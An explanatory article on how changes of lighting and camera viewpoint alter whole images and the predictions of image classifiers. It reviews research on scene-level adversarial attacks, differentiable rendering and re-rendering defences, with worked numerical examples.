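# How changes of lighting and viewpoint affect a whole image and a neural network's prediction

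## How a change of light or camera reaches every pixel

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "mailbox" or "banana". It learns its rules from many labelled pictures. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have known that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the grid can make such a network choose the wrong label. In most of the large literature on these attacks and the defences against them, each pixel can change independently of the pixels around it.

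When somebody moves a lamp or turns a camera, almost every pixel in the picture changes at once, and optics and the layout of the scene determine how much each one changes. Cameras on cars and robots constantly record such changes, whereas adjusting each of tens of thousands of pixels separately normally requires access to the image file. This difference affects how easily an attacker can fool a network, what the usual explanations of the network's output mean, and what an engineer can guarantee about that output when the light or the viewpoint shifts.

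Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, described the route from the world to a prediction as two functions, one after the other:

prediction = f(r(X))

Here X is a list of numbers, called scene parameters, that describe the scene and the camera: the lamp's position and strength, the direction each surface faces, and the direction the camera points. The function r is a renderer, a program that computes an image from scene parameters, and f is the network. A pixel attack changes the image after r has produced it, whereas a scene attack changes X, and r then computes the image from the changed X. Many scene parameters have what Zeng and colleagues call a non-local effect, meaning that a change to one of them alters many pixels together, in proportions the attacker cannot choose.

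### From a lamp to a number

In *Image Formation*, lecture notes from Columbia University, Nayar treats an image as the projection of a three-dimensional scene onto a plane, with a geometric side that determines which point of the scene lands on which pixel and a photometric side that determines how bright that pixel is. Moving a lamp doesn't change the geometry, so it is the easier case to start with.

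When light from a lamp reaches a point on a clay pot, the clay absorbs part of it and scatters the rest. The camera's lens gathers a little of the scattered light, and one cell of the sensor records a number. According to Nayar (2025), in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, that number depends on the illumination, the orientation of the surface at that point, and the reflectance of the material, which is how it redirects incoming light. Vision researchers express the orientation as a surface normal, an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface.

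Reflectance can be complicated. A perfect mirror takes light from one direction and sends it out in one direction only. Clay, plaster and paper are simpler to describe, because light enters the material, bounces around among its particles and comes out over a wide range of directions. An ideal matte surface looks equally bright from everywhere, a model that Johann Heinrich Lambert introduced in 1760. One number is enough to describe such a surface: its albedo, the share of incoming light that it reflects, which runs from 0 for perfect black to 1 for perfect white. The brightness of a pixel that shows a matte surface is then

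pixel = albedo × max(0, normal · light direction)

The dot stands for the dot product of two arrows of length one, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The formula uses the cosine because a beam that strikes a surface head-on spreads over a larger patch as the surface tilts away, so each point receives less light. At 90° the light grazes the surface and the pixel is 0. Past 90° the surface faces away from the lamp and the cosine is negative, so the formula replaces it with zero.

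Nayar's full version also contains the strength of the lamp and the square of its distance. Both stay fixed here and are included in the unit of brightness. Even the full version omits the distance from the surface to the camera, because it has two effects on a pixel's brightness that cancel. As the camera moves away, each pixel gathers light from a larger patch of surface, but the lens catches less light from each point of that patch.

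Cast shadows, glossy highlights, and light that bounces from one object to another before reaching the camera are more serious omissions. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) accepted all these omissions in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* to build a fast renderer for attacking image classifiers. Their renderer adds up the matte formula over light from every direction and describes that light with spherical harmonics, a family of smooth patterns on a sphere.

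Inferring a scene from its brightness is much harder than computing brightness from a known scene. A pixel value of 0.2 could come from a surface with albedo 0.2 that faces the lamp or from one with albedo 0.4 that tilts 60° away from it, and that value alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Four points under one lamp

Four surface points, each filling one pixel, are enough to show how turning a lamp's light changes an image. All the arrows lie in one plane, so a single angle describes each. The light starts at 0° and turns to 10°.

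| Point | Albedo | Normal | Pixel, light at 0° | Pixel, light at 10° | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0° | 0.800 | 0.788 | −0.012 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 30° | 0.693 | 0.752 | +0.059 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60° | 0.200 | 0.257 | +0.057 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −30° | 0.346 | 0.306 | −0.040 |

Changing one number, the light's angle, changed the values of all four pixels. Points 2 and 3 face the side the light turned toward, so they brighten, while point 4 faces the other way and darkens. Point 1 faced the lamp directly before the turn and loses only 1.5% of its brightness, because the cosine is almost flat near its peak.

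No lamp angle brightens point 2 by 0.059 and leaves the other three points unchanged. Controlling the lamp's strength as well gives an attacker only a little more freedom. As long as the lamp reaches all four points, each pixel is a weighted sum of the light's horizontal and vertical components, with fixed weights, so the attacker can choose only two numbers to control four pixels. In a three-dimensional scene, an attacker with a single distant lamp can choose only three, even if the image has a million pixels.

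Other physical changes are local. Lowering the albedo of point 2 from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers pixel 2 by 0.087 and doesn't change the others. Tilting the surface at a single point is also local, if the scene model allows it. Turning the normal of point 3 from 60° to 50° raises only pixel 3, by 0.057. Zeng and colleagues made the same distinction among their scene parameters. One of their renderers stores a separate surface normal for each position in the image, so changing one entry has a very local effect, whereas the illumination affects the whole scene.

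Real rooms are more complicated than the four-point example. When a lamp moves, highlights move across glossy objects, and the edges of shadows move across the floor, changing the pixels they cross abruptly rather than gradually. Even repainting one wall can affect other surfaces, since a red wall tints the white wall beside it. These effects complicate the pattern of pixel changes, but the pattern still follows from the position of the lamp and the contents of the room.

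### When the camera turns or moves

A camera acts through geometry. Under a fixed lamp, a matte point has the same brightness from every viewpoint, so when the camera turns, the point keeps its brightness and lands on a different pixel. (A simple lens also dims the image toward its edges, an effect that designers of compound lenses try to minimise.)

How far the point moves depends on the focal length, which in a pinhole camera is the distance from the pinhole to the image plane. With a focal length of 500 pixel widths, a point at angle θ from the direction the camera faces lands 500 × tan θ pixels from the centre of the image. If the camera then turns by 2°, the point that was at the centre moves about 17 pixels. A point 250 pixels from the centre starts at an angle of 26.6°. The turn increases that angle to 28.6°, which moves the point outward by about 22 pixels, to 272 pixels from the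 centre. The matching point on the opposite side moves inward by about 21 pixels. Even turning the camera without moving it therefore stretches some parts of the image more than others.

The distance to each point appears nowhere in this arithmetic. *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views*, a chapter of Durand's draft textbook, explains why. All the points along one line of sight land on the same pixel. Turning the camera about its optical centre swings that whole line by the same angle, so the points on it still share a pixel afterwards, the near ones and the far ones alike. In matrix form the rule is

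H = K R K⁻¹

where K holds the camera's own constants, such as its focal length, and R is the rotation. Reading from the right, K⁻¹ converts a pixel into a line of sight, R rotates that line, and K converts it back into a pixel. Geometers call such a mapping a homography. The chapter *Homographies*, from the vision textbook by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, derives the same rule and adds that it also covers a moving camera if the scene is flat.

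The turn's effect on a pixel's brightness depends on the picture. In the middle of a blank wall, a shift of 17 pixels changes nothing. At the boundary between a wall of brightness 0.8 and a door of brightness 0.2, the same shift changes a strip 17 pixels wide from one value to the other. Each pixel in that strip changes by 0.6, about ten times the largest change the lamp produced.

Moving the camera sideways brings distance back in. A point then shifts by

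shift = focal length × sideways movement ÷ distance

An exercise from the Colorado School of Mines also uses a focal length of 500 pixels, with camera positions 10 cm apart. A point that shifts by 10 pixels between the two images is 5 m away. By the same formula, a point 1 m away would shift by 50 pixels and a point 50 m away by 1 pixel.

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift farther across the image than distant ones, which uncovers some surfaces and hides others. Suppose a cup stands 1 m from the camera in front of a wall at 5 m, and the camera moves 10 cm. The image of the cup shifts 50 pixels and the image of the wall shifts 10. A strip of wall 40 pixels wide, absent from the first photograph, appears on one side of the cup, and a strip of the same width disappears on the other. If the camera only turns, a programmer can compute the new view from the old photograph, except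 for a band that enters at the edge of the frame. Computing the view after the camera moves also requires the three-dimensional position of every point and some knowledge of what was behind the cup.

### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network get it wrong. Liu and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with exposing this weakness of deep networks in 2014, using noise too faint for people to notice. They credit 2015 work by Goodfellow and colleagues with leading to the usual way of scoring attacks, in which the attacker may make any change up to a fixed size. The set of permitted changes is a norm ball.

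A norm is a measure of the size of a list of numbers, and there are several kinds. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the four-point example, turning the lamp by 10° changes the image by 0.059 in the maximum norm and 0.092 in the Euclidean norm.

Limiting how much each pixel can change works well for faint noise but poorly for camera movement. A person might not notice a 2° turn of the camera, yet it changes some pixels by 0.6, and noise of that size would ruin the picture. Liu and colleagues proposed using norm balls to limit changes in the scene parameters instead, partly because this allows large changes that still look natural. In one experiment, they let each lighting coefficient change by at most 0.1 and each surface point move by at most 0.002 along any axis.

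Zeng and colleagues limited their attacks by how much the pixels changed, because scene parameters have different units and ranges, and there is no obvious way to convert, say, a degree of rotation into a unit of lamp power. This let them compare a scene attack directly with a pixel attack on the same image, which is an advantage for lamps, whose effect on a matte scene is mostly gentle. For camera movements, a limit in degrees or centimetres seems more sensible, since the pixel norm mostly reflects how many sharp edges the picture contains.

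### From pixel gradients to scene parameters

An attacker who can change an image only by a limited amount must choose whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The pixel gradient gives this direction. Its entry for each pixel is the rate at which the network's score changes when only that pixel changes. The software that trains networks can compute all the entries in one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method, a popular attack, changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry.

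Pixel gradients are also used to explain predictions. A heat map, also known as a saliency map or attribution map, gives each pixel a score for its part in a prediction and displays the scores as colours over the photograph. The simplest kind shows the size of each pixel's gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a change in that pixel when all the others stay the same.

For a scene parameter, every pixel that responds has to enter the calculation. The chain rule of calculus combines them:

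effect of the parameter on the score = sum over all pixels of (pixel gradient × the pixel's response to the parameter)

Or, with S for the score, Iᵢ for the brightness of pixel i and θ for the scene parameter:

dS/dθ = Σᵢ (∂S/∂Iᵢ) × (∂Iᵢ/∂θ)

Liu and colleagues built their attacks on this rule. The first factor comes from the network. The second comes from a differentiable renderer, which can compute both the image and how each pixel would respond to a small change in each scene parameter. An ordinary renderer does not compute these responses.

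This is easy for the colour of a matte surface. In the four-point example, a pixel's response to the lamp's angle is the albedo times the sine of the angle from the light to the normal. Edges are harder. *Differentiable Rendering*, a survey of the field by Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), attributes the difficulty to the way a renderer selects triangles. Graphics programs usually describe a shape as a mesh of triangles, and for each pixel the renderer selects the nearest triangle that covers it, which is an all-or-nothing choice. If a white triangle is set against black ones, a pixel inside it has brightness 1 and stays at 1 when the triangle's corner moves very slightly. The calculated response is therefore zero, even though moving the corner far enough would turn the pixel black. Some differentiable renderers avoid this problem by blurring the edges of objects, and others by using information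 from neighbouring pixels.

Another, cruder method works with any renderer. Zeng and colleagues used it with their more realistic renderer. They moved one parameter slightly up and slightly down, rendered the scene both times, and divided the difference in the network's output by the distance between the two settings. This requires two renderings for every parameter at every step.

A simple network for the four points multiplies their pixel values by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adds the results to get a score. These weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A positive score means "cup" and a negative one means "bowl". With the light at 0°, the score is −0.039, so the network's answer is "bowl".

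The responses of the four pixels to the lamp's angle, per radian, are 0, +0.40, +0.35 and −0.20. Multiplying each by its weight and adding gives about 0.146 per radian, and since 10° is 0.175 radians, the chain rule predicts a rise of roughly 0.026. The exact changes in the table, multiplied by the weights, are −0.012, −0.059, +0.057 and +0.040, which also add up to about +0.026. The decreases from points 1 and 2 cancel most of the increase from points 3 and 4. The score rises to −0.013 and the answer is still "bowl".

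If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.059, the change the lamp caused at point 2, an attacker can raise pixels 1 and 3 and lower pixels 2 and 4. Each change then has the same sign as its weight, so nothing cancels and the score rises by 4 × 0.059, or about 0.236. This is nine times the lamp's effect, and it flips the answer to "cup". Changes of 0.01 per pixel would have been enough to flip it. The lamp can also flip the answer, but only if it turns past 15°, by which point pixel 3 has changed by 0.083.

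The maximum norm somewhat overstates the pixel attack's advantage, because it lets all four pixels change by as much as the one pixel the lamp changed most. The lamp's change has a Euclidean norm of 0.092. Free pixel changes of that size can raise the score by 0.184, which is still about seven times as much as the lamp raises it.

Somebody could reproduce the free changes in the scene by repainting it. With the light at 0°, this would take albedos of about 0.86, 0.73, 0.52 and 0.33, which agrees with the observation by Zeng and colleagues that a pixel attack amounts to a separate change of albedo at each pixel. However, each of the four albedos has to be painted separately, and an ordinary photograph would need many thousands of these changes.

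Larger images should widen the gap. If the signs of the pixel gradient were unrelated to the signs of the lamp's pattern, the lamp's contributions would partly cancel, and their sum would typically grow with the square root of the number of pixels. The sum of the free changes grows in direct proportion to the number of pixels, so a hundred times as many pixels would make the gap about ten times as wide.

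That estimate depends heavily on the assumption about signs, which a network could easily violate. If the weights in the example had been −1, +1, +1 and −1, they would have matched the signs of the lamp's pattern exactly. The same 10° turn would then have raised the score by 0.168, which is 71% of what free pixel changes can achieve.

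## Looking for a physical scene behind a pixel attack

In the four-point example, the same turn of the lamp had about 11% of the effect of free pixel changes with one set of weights and 71% with another. Only experiments can show which case a trained network resembles more, and Zeng and colleagues ran two. In the first, they took pixel attacks that had already fooled a network and searched for a change in the scene that would produce the same picture. In the second, they attacked the scene directly and counted how often a change of light, material or shape fooled the network.

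### The renderers and the searches

Zeng and colleagues took their objects from 55 categories of ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional computer models. They trained two well-known networks, AlexNet (8 layers) and ResNet-34 (34 layers), to recognise rendered images of these models. On images of new objects, AlexNet was right 73.59% of the time and ResNet-34 79.35%. For the attacks, they kept 233 images that both networks classified correctly, chosen from those on which ResNet-34 was most confident. These images were probably harder to attack than average.

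One of the two renderers was differentiable. It took three groups of scene parameters, and the camera stayed fixed:

- a surface normal for each position in the image, stored as two angles
- a map of how much light arrives from each direction
- a set of numbers for the material, describing both matte and glossy reflection

The attack applied the fast gradient sign method to these parameters instead of to pixels and repeated it for up to 120 steps to lower the probability of the correct label.

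The other renderer was Blender, a 3D graphics program that produces more realistic images but doesn't provide derivatives. With Blender, the attack controlled only 14 numbers. Five described the lighting (the strength of the ambient light, and the strength and position of a lamp), and the other nine described the object's colour, position and rotation, with three numbers for each. The attack estimated the derivatives by nudging each number up and down, a method called zeroth-order search.

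Both attacks had to keep the picture looking almost the same. With the differentiable renderer, no colour value could move more than 18 levels from the original, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the program cut any larger change back to that limit. With Blender, the search used a penalty that grew with the square of the pixel changes.

### Searching for a scene that matches the attack

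If somebody could reproduce a pixel attack by moving a lamp or swapping a material, the attack would be a physical danger as well as a digital one. To look for such cases, Zeng and colleagues changed the search's goal. It now adjusted the normals, light and material to bring the rendered image as close as possible to the attacked one. They measured closeness as the sum of absolute pixel differences and tried two optimisation methods with three step sizes each.

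For AlexNet, the distance hardly fell. The pixel attack had fooled the network on all 233 images, but AlexNet gave the same wrong label to only 8 of the images that the search produced and classified the vast majority correctly.

In the four-point example, the pixel attack adds 0.059 to pixels 1 and 3 and subtracts 0.059 from pixels 2 and 4. Somebody who controls the lamp's angle and strength gets closest to that pattern by turning the light about 2° and dimming it by about 1%. This image is only 1.2% closer to the attacked image in Euclidean distance than the original was. The network's score for the resulting image is about −0.033, so the answer goes back from "cup" to "bowl".

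Zeng and colleagues thought this result might offer a defence. Given a suspicious picture, a program would search for the scene that best accounts for it, render that scene, and pass the new image to the network. The new image would leave out anything in the picture that no scene could have produced. This is a form of analysis by synthesis, in which a program interprets an image by trying to recreate it.

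However, the experiment is weaker evidence for the defence than the 8 cases suggest. The search started from the scene that produced the clean image. If it barely moved, its final rendering was still close to the clean image, and a network that had classified the clean image correctly would naturally classify the rendering correctly too. A defender with only a photograph doesn't have that starting point and has to infer the shape, light and material from pixels that the attacker has altered.

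### Attacking the scene directly

The table gives the results of direct attacks with the differentiable renderer. To measure the visible change, Zeng and colleagues added up the squared changes in each pixel's three colour values, averaged these sums over the image and took the square root. Colour values run from 0 to 1 and the visible change is given in thousandths, so a figure of 10 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 in each colour value.

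| What the attack could change | AlexNet fooled | Visible change | ResNet-34 fooled | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 100% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

Changing the light fooled ResNet-34 on about 33 of the 233 images, and changing the material fooled it on 8. On average, the lighting changes were 4.5 to 5.7 times as large as the pixel changes. These averages probably cover only successful attacks. If so, they understate the difference, because they leave out the images on which no lighting change worked.

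With Blender, the gap between pixel attacks and scene attacks was wider. Of 102 images, pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 99 within 500 steps and ResNet-34 on all 102 within 200. Scene attacks with the same step limits fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6. Zeng and colleagues describe the successful scene attacks as slight rotations, shifts and minor changes of lighting, which a sufficiently precise robot could in theory carry out on a real object. They also switched groups of parameters on and off to see which ones an attack depended on.

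They repeated the experiments on visual question answering, where a network receives an image and a question about it. The attacks used 100 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, on which the network had answered every question correctly. With the differentiable renderer, attacks on pixels succeeded 96.33% of the time. Attacks that changed surface normals succeeded 83.67% of the time, illumination 48.67%, material 8.33%, and all three together 90.67%. The order is the same as for classification, but changing the illumination was considerably more effective than it was there.

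Some wrong answers were absurd. After one attack, the network answered "no" to a question about an object's shape, even though the wording of the question alone should have ruled that out.

With Blender, scene attacks on the question-answering network succeeded on 22 of the 100 images within 500 steps. Pixel attacks succeeded on 66 in the same number of steps, and on 93 with 1,200 steps. Many of the 22 scene attacks worked mainly by changing the colour of the object that the question was about. Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that the penalty on pixel changes had kept the colours close enough to the originals that the network's new answers were still wrong.

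### The cost of having few directions

An attacker who can change an image in only a few ways usually needs a larger change to alter the network's prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much larger the change needs to be when the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions of change in a space with d dimensions, one for each colour value in the image.

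The result is easiest to see when the score is linear, so that its gradient is the same everywhere. An attacker with complete freedom moves straight along the gradient, and the score changes in proportion to the gradient's length. For an attacker with m directions, only the part of the gradient that lies within those directions counts. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of its squared components along d perpendicular directions, and m random directions capture a share of about m/d. The usable part of the gradient therefore has a length of about √(m/d) times the whole, and the attacker has to make up for the loss with a larger change:

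smallest change within m random directions ≈ √(d/m) × smallest free change

Both sizes are Euclidean norms. If m is one hundredth of d, the attacker needs a change ten times as large, which may still be hard to see. The estimate is reliable when m is in the hundreds but much looser when the attacker has only one or two directions.

Real networks aren't linear, so the boundary between two labels can curve. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a similar rule holds if the boundary is flat enough, and the curvature their proof allows shrinks in proportion to m/d. They also measured the smallest changes for several trained networks, including two large photograph classifiers, VGG-F and VGG-19. For values of m from d/4 down to d/100, these changes were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the size the formula predicts. So these networks' boundaries seem fairly flat near ordinary images.

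Many networks take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528. If the 14 Blender parameters acted in random directions, an attacker would need a change about √(150,528 / 14), or 104, times as large as a pixel attack. The pixel attacks on ResNet-34 in the table had a visible change of 0.0051, so the attacker would need a change of 0.53, which would shift a typical colour value by about 30% of its full range. A shift that large would ruin the picture, yet slight rotations and small changes of light fooled the networks on a few images.

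Real scene parameters change an image in structured ways, whereas a random direction in pixel space looks like coloured noise. Rotating an object mostly changes pixels along its outline and inner edges, where a network that recognises shapes is likely to be sensitive. Adjusting a lamp brightens and darkens large areas smoothly, which a network may have learned to ignore if its training images showed objects under many kinds of light.

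A scene parameter can therefore overlap with the gradient more or less than a random direction would. In the four-point example, a change in a random direction would typically need to be √4, or 2, times as large as a free change. The change produced by turning the lamp has to be about 7 times as large with the first set of weights and only 1.1 times as large with the second. The formula also assumes that the permitted changes form a flat space, but the image of a turning object follows a curved path through the space of possible images.

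Fawzi and colleagues tried one set of directions that were not purely random, built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and scaled at random. The image had about 228 dimensions for every direction available to the attacker, so the formula predicts a factor of 15. A combination of these words too faint to see changed the network's label to "pineapple". They suggested that the rule holds approximately for patterns whose statistics are close to random. Small words scattered across an image probably fit that description better than the effect of a single lamp.

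### How much depends on the method

Surface normals account for most of the success of the combined scene attacks. Changing the normals alone fooled the networks on 88% to 89% of images, and also changing light and material raised this to about 94%. The rendered images had 448 × 448 pixels, so a normal map with two angles per pixel contains about 400,000 numbers, which gives the attack nearly as much freedom as a pixel attack. To carry it out on a real object, someone would have to engrave the surface with a pattern as fine as the pixels. The results for illumination, material and Blender are better evidence about changes that affect the whole image.

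An attacker who can paint an object's texture freely has much of the freedom of a pixel attack, at least on the visible part of the object. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that this is because, for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, a simple renderer makes each pixel a weighted sum of points in the texture, plus a constant. Choosing textures that fool a network across many poses made these attacks possible on physical objects. *MeshAdv* (2018) changes either the texture or the shape of a mesh, and some of the resulting objects also fooled networks when drawn by a different renderer, whose workings the attack had not used.

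The search for a matching scene may have failed because the search method was weak. With hundreds of thousands of free normals to adjust, it should have been able to get at least somewhat closer to the attacked image. Zeng and colleagues wrote that either no matching scene exists or their optimisation methods could not find it. They also called their rendering model imperfect. A useful check would be to alter a scene in a known way, render it, and see whether the same search can recover the alteration. If it failed there too, its failure on pixel attacks would be only weak evidence that no matching scene exists.

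The way matte surfaces reflect light also explains why changing the surface normals could fool the networks so often without reproducing the pixel attacks. Tilting a matte surface under white light multiplies a pixel's three colour values by the same factor, so it can't raise the red value and lower the blue. Copying a particular pattern of noise requires such changes, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label can use any pattern that produces one.

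The small number of successes with Blender may also be partly due to the search method, which had to estimate every derivative from extra renderings. Zeng and colleagues expected a more powerful optimiser to find more scene attacks. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes a renderer that computes derivatives with respect to the camera and an object's position and shape. An attack using this renderer adjusted 2,256 parameters of a street scene. After five steps, the image classifier VGG16 gave "handrail" as the most likely label for a stop sign.

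Moving only a lamp or a camera might not have been enough. The 2,256 parameters included the camera's pose, the light's strength and the sun's position, but nearly all of them must have been displacements of the corners of the sign's mesh. By the random-direction formula, having 2,256 parameters instead of 14 would lower the penalty from about 104 to about 8.

The Blender experiments penalized pixel changes, which gave pixel attacks a further advantage. Slight rotations change the pixels along an object's outline, so they incurred a large penalty. Limiting changes in the scene parameters instead, as Liu and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

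With the differentiable renderer, though, the limit of 18 levels made almost no difference. In attacks on ResNet-34, the program clipped an average of 6.3 of the about 200,000 pixels per image for normals, 1.6 for illumination and none for material. Either the steps were too small and too few to change illumination and material much, or no change to them would have fooled the network. A longer search with larger steps could help distinguish these explanations.

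### Later tests of re-rendering

An early analysis-by-synthesis defence trained a separate image-generating model for each class, without a three-dimensional scene, and searched every model for the image closest to the input. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it seemed to have very low robustness to changes limited in the maximum norm. A black-and-white version did better but could not handle colour. The method would also be hard to use with many classes, since each class needs its own model and search.

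*Allegory of the Cave* (Päivänsalo, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea from 2017 more directly with 3DPure, a defence built from existing parts. The program removes the background from a photograph and passes the object to TripoSR, a network that predicts a three-dimensional model from a single image. The program then renders the model from the original viewpoint, and CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text, labels the resulting image.

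The experiments included two main kinds of attack. Noise attacks changed each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, in 40 steps. Patch attacks replaced a 64 × 64 pixel square, about 8% of the image, with any pattern the attacker chose. The baselines were strong JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. The table shows CLIP's accuracy in percent, with the patch placed on the object and DiffPure at its stronger setting.

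| Images | Attack | No defence | Strong JPEG | DiffPure | Re-rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CO3D) | None | 80.6 | 68.2 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Everyday objects (CO3D) | Noise | 3.6 | 38.0 | 59.3 | 43.0 |
| Everyday objects (CO3D) | Patch | 8.4 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 101 object categories (Caltech101) | None | 90.3 | 74.9 | 86.3 | 75.7 |
| 101 object categories (Caltech101) | Noise | 11.3 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 56.5 |
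| 101 object categories (Caltech101) | Patch | 8.9 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 60.4 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | None | 64.2 | 41.5 | 46.1 | 41.0 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | Noise | 2.3 | 22.2 | 34.4 | 25.4 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | Patch | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 18.3 |

Against noise, re-rendering does roughly as well as heavy JPEG compression, which involves no scene, and worse than DiffPure. Much of its benefit there could come from losing fine detail. Against patches, it does far better than both, probably because a flat, arbitrary pattern makes little sense as part of the object, so the reconstruction drops or distorts it. Re-rendering also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, most of all for the bird species, where small markings matter.

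The attacks in this test targeted only CLIP, not the reconstruction. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to compute gradients through the entire process, from the photograph to the three-dimensional model to the label. Päivänsalo and colleagues called testing such an attack critical but left it for later. Until then, the figures are best read as accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

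Re-rendering can also preserve an attack, if the scene model is flexible enough to store it. In *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until their renderings match a set of photographs. They added nearly invisible noise to photographs of eight objects, built a model of each object from 35 of the altered photographs, and used CLIP to classify new renderings of the models.

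With models built from clean photographs, CLIP's accuracy was 95.4% from the original viewpoints and 91.2% from six new viewpoints per object that were not used to build the models. With models built from altered photographs, accuracy fell to 12.5% from the original viewpoints and 35.4% from the new ones. The higher accuracy from new viewpoints suggests that part of the noise depended on the camera's position, but six images per object is a small sample, and results for single objects ranged from 0% to 83%.

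The result fits the observation by Zeng and colleagues that pixel noise is equivalent to a separate change of albedo at each point. A model that can give every blob its own colour can store much of the noise in those colours, but not reliably. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that standard Gaussian splatting aims for realistic images and does not guarantee that the fine patterns an attack relies on will survive. A defender would want a scene model flexible enough to reproduce the object but not the attack, and the bird results show how hard that is to achieve.

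An attacker can also target the reconstruction step. Some networks predict a Gaussian-splatting scene from a few images in a single pass, without fitting each scene separately. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that imperceptible changes to the input images could severely damage the scenes these networks produce. TripoSR, which 3DPure uses, also predicts 3D models in a single pass, so 3DPure might be vulnerable to a similar attack.

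Other researchers have built three-dimensional structure into the classifier itself. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adjusts an object's pose and shape until its rendering matches the image. The method compares features, the numbers that a network computes from each part of an image, instead of raw pixels. It was much more robust than conventional networks when part of the object was hidden or the test images came from a different source.

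*NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each class as a box covered with about 1,100 feature vectors. On ordinary test images, its classifier was about as accurate as four standard networks, at 99.5%. With parts of the objects hidden, it averaged 81.6%, against 75.8% for the best of the others. On photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather, it reached 85.2%, against 64.2%. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) later grouped these feature vectors into a small number of concepts, making it easier to see which parts of an object led to a prediction.

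These gains don't show that NOVUM would resist a pixel attack. The tests covered hidden parts, blur, weather and other accidental problems, and none of the images had been altered to fool NOVUM. An ordinary network, ResNet-50, still computes the features from the pixels. To save time, NOVUM uses the three-dimensional arrangement of the feature vectors only to estimate the object's pose, not to choose a label. Noise that changed the features could therefore change the label without arranging them into a consistent object.

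A robot can collect more evidence by moving its camera. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a system that views a scene from several positions, choosing each movement to reduce the uncertainty an adversarial patch causes. Within a few steps, the system resisted patches substantially better than earlier defences, and its accuracy on scenes without patches stayed the same or improved. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends this approach, also for patches in three-dimensional environments.

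## Fooling a classifier by changing only the lighting

The lighting attacks by Zeng and colleagues had to keep every colour value close to the original, and most of them failed. Liu and colleagues removed this limit and measured each attack by how much it changed the light. One of their comparisons includes lighting changes that alter a pixel's value by 82% of its full range. The case for measuring attacks by the change in light depends on how much ordinary lighting changes alter a picture, which face recognition researchers measured in the 1990s.

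### The same face under light from the left and the right

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, used photographs of 25 men without beards, moustaches or glasses. Each man had one photograph lit from the left and one lit from the right, with the camera and his head in the same position. A face counted as missed if the man's two photographs differed more from each other than his photograph differed from that of at least one other man in the same light.

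Comparing raw brightness values failed to match any of the 25 faces correctly. Each man's photograph was closer to the photographs of all 24 other men than to his own photograph lit from the other side.

Adini and colleagues then tried 107 ways of processing the photographs to reduce the effect of lighting, such as keeping only the edges or filtering for stripes of a certain width and direction. Most of these still missed more than half of the faces, and the best missed 20%. The best emphasised horizontal features, perhaps because eyes and mouths run horizontally. People did much better on the same task.

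These results are a serious problem for norm balls measured in pixels. If a ball around a photograph of one man lit from the left is large enough to include the same man lit from the right, it also includes the other 24 men. A face-recognition program should not give the same answer everywhere in that ball, because the correct answer changes. A ball of lighting changes around the photograph contains only pictures of the same man, however much the pixels change.

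### Light as a sum of smooth patterns

Measuring a change in lighting requires a way to describe lighting with numbers. Each direction from which light can reach an object corresponds to a point on a large sphere around it, and a lighting condition gives a brightness for every point. Spherical harmonics are a standard set of patterns on this sphere, sorted into bands from coarse to fine. Adding them in the right amounts can reproduce any lighting condition, much as adding pure tones can reproduce a sound.

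Band 0 has a single pattern, with equally bright light from every direction. Band 1 has three patterns, which make the light brighter on one side and darker on the opposite side, along the left-right, up-down and front-back axes. The five patterns in band 2 vary twice as fast, for example with bright light at both ends of an axis and darkness around the middle. In general, band *l* has 2*l* + 1 patterns.

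Liu and colleagues used bands 0 to 6, which contain 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 = 49 patterns. Each pattern has a separate amount, or coefficient, for red, green and blue light, so 49 × 3 = 147 numbers describe the lighting. The separate colours let the attack tint the light as well as move it around. These bands can't represent a small spotlight with a sharp edge, which would need much finer bands. Liu and colleagues regard this limit as an advantage, since everyday light mostly varies slowly with direction.

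### Why nine patterns are nearly enough

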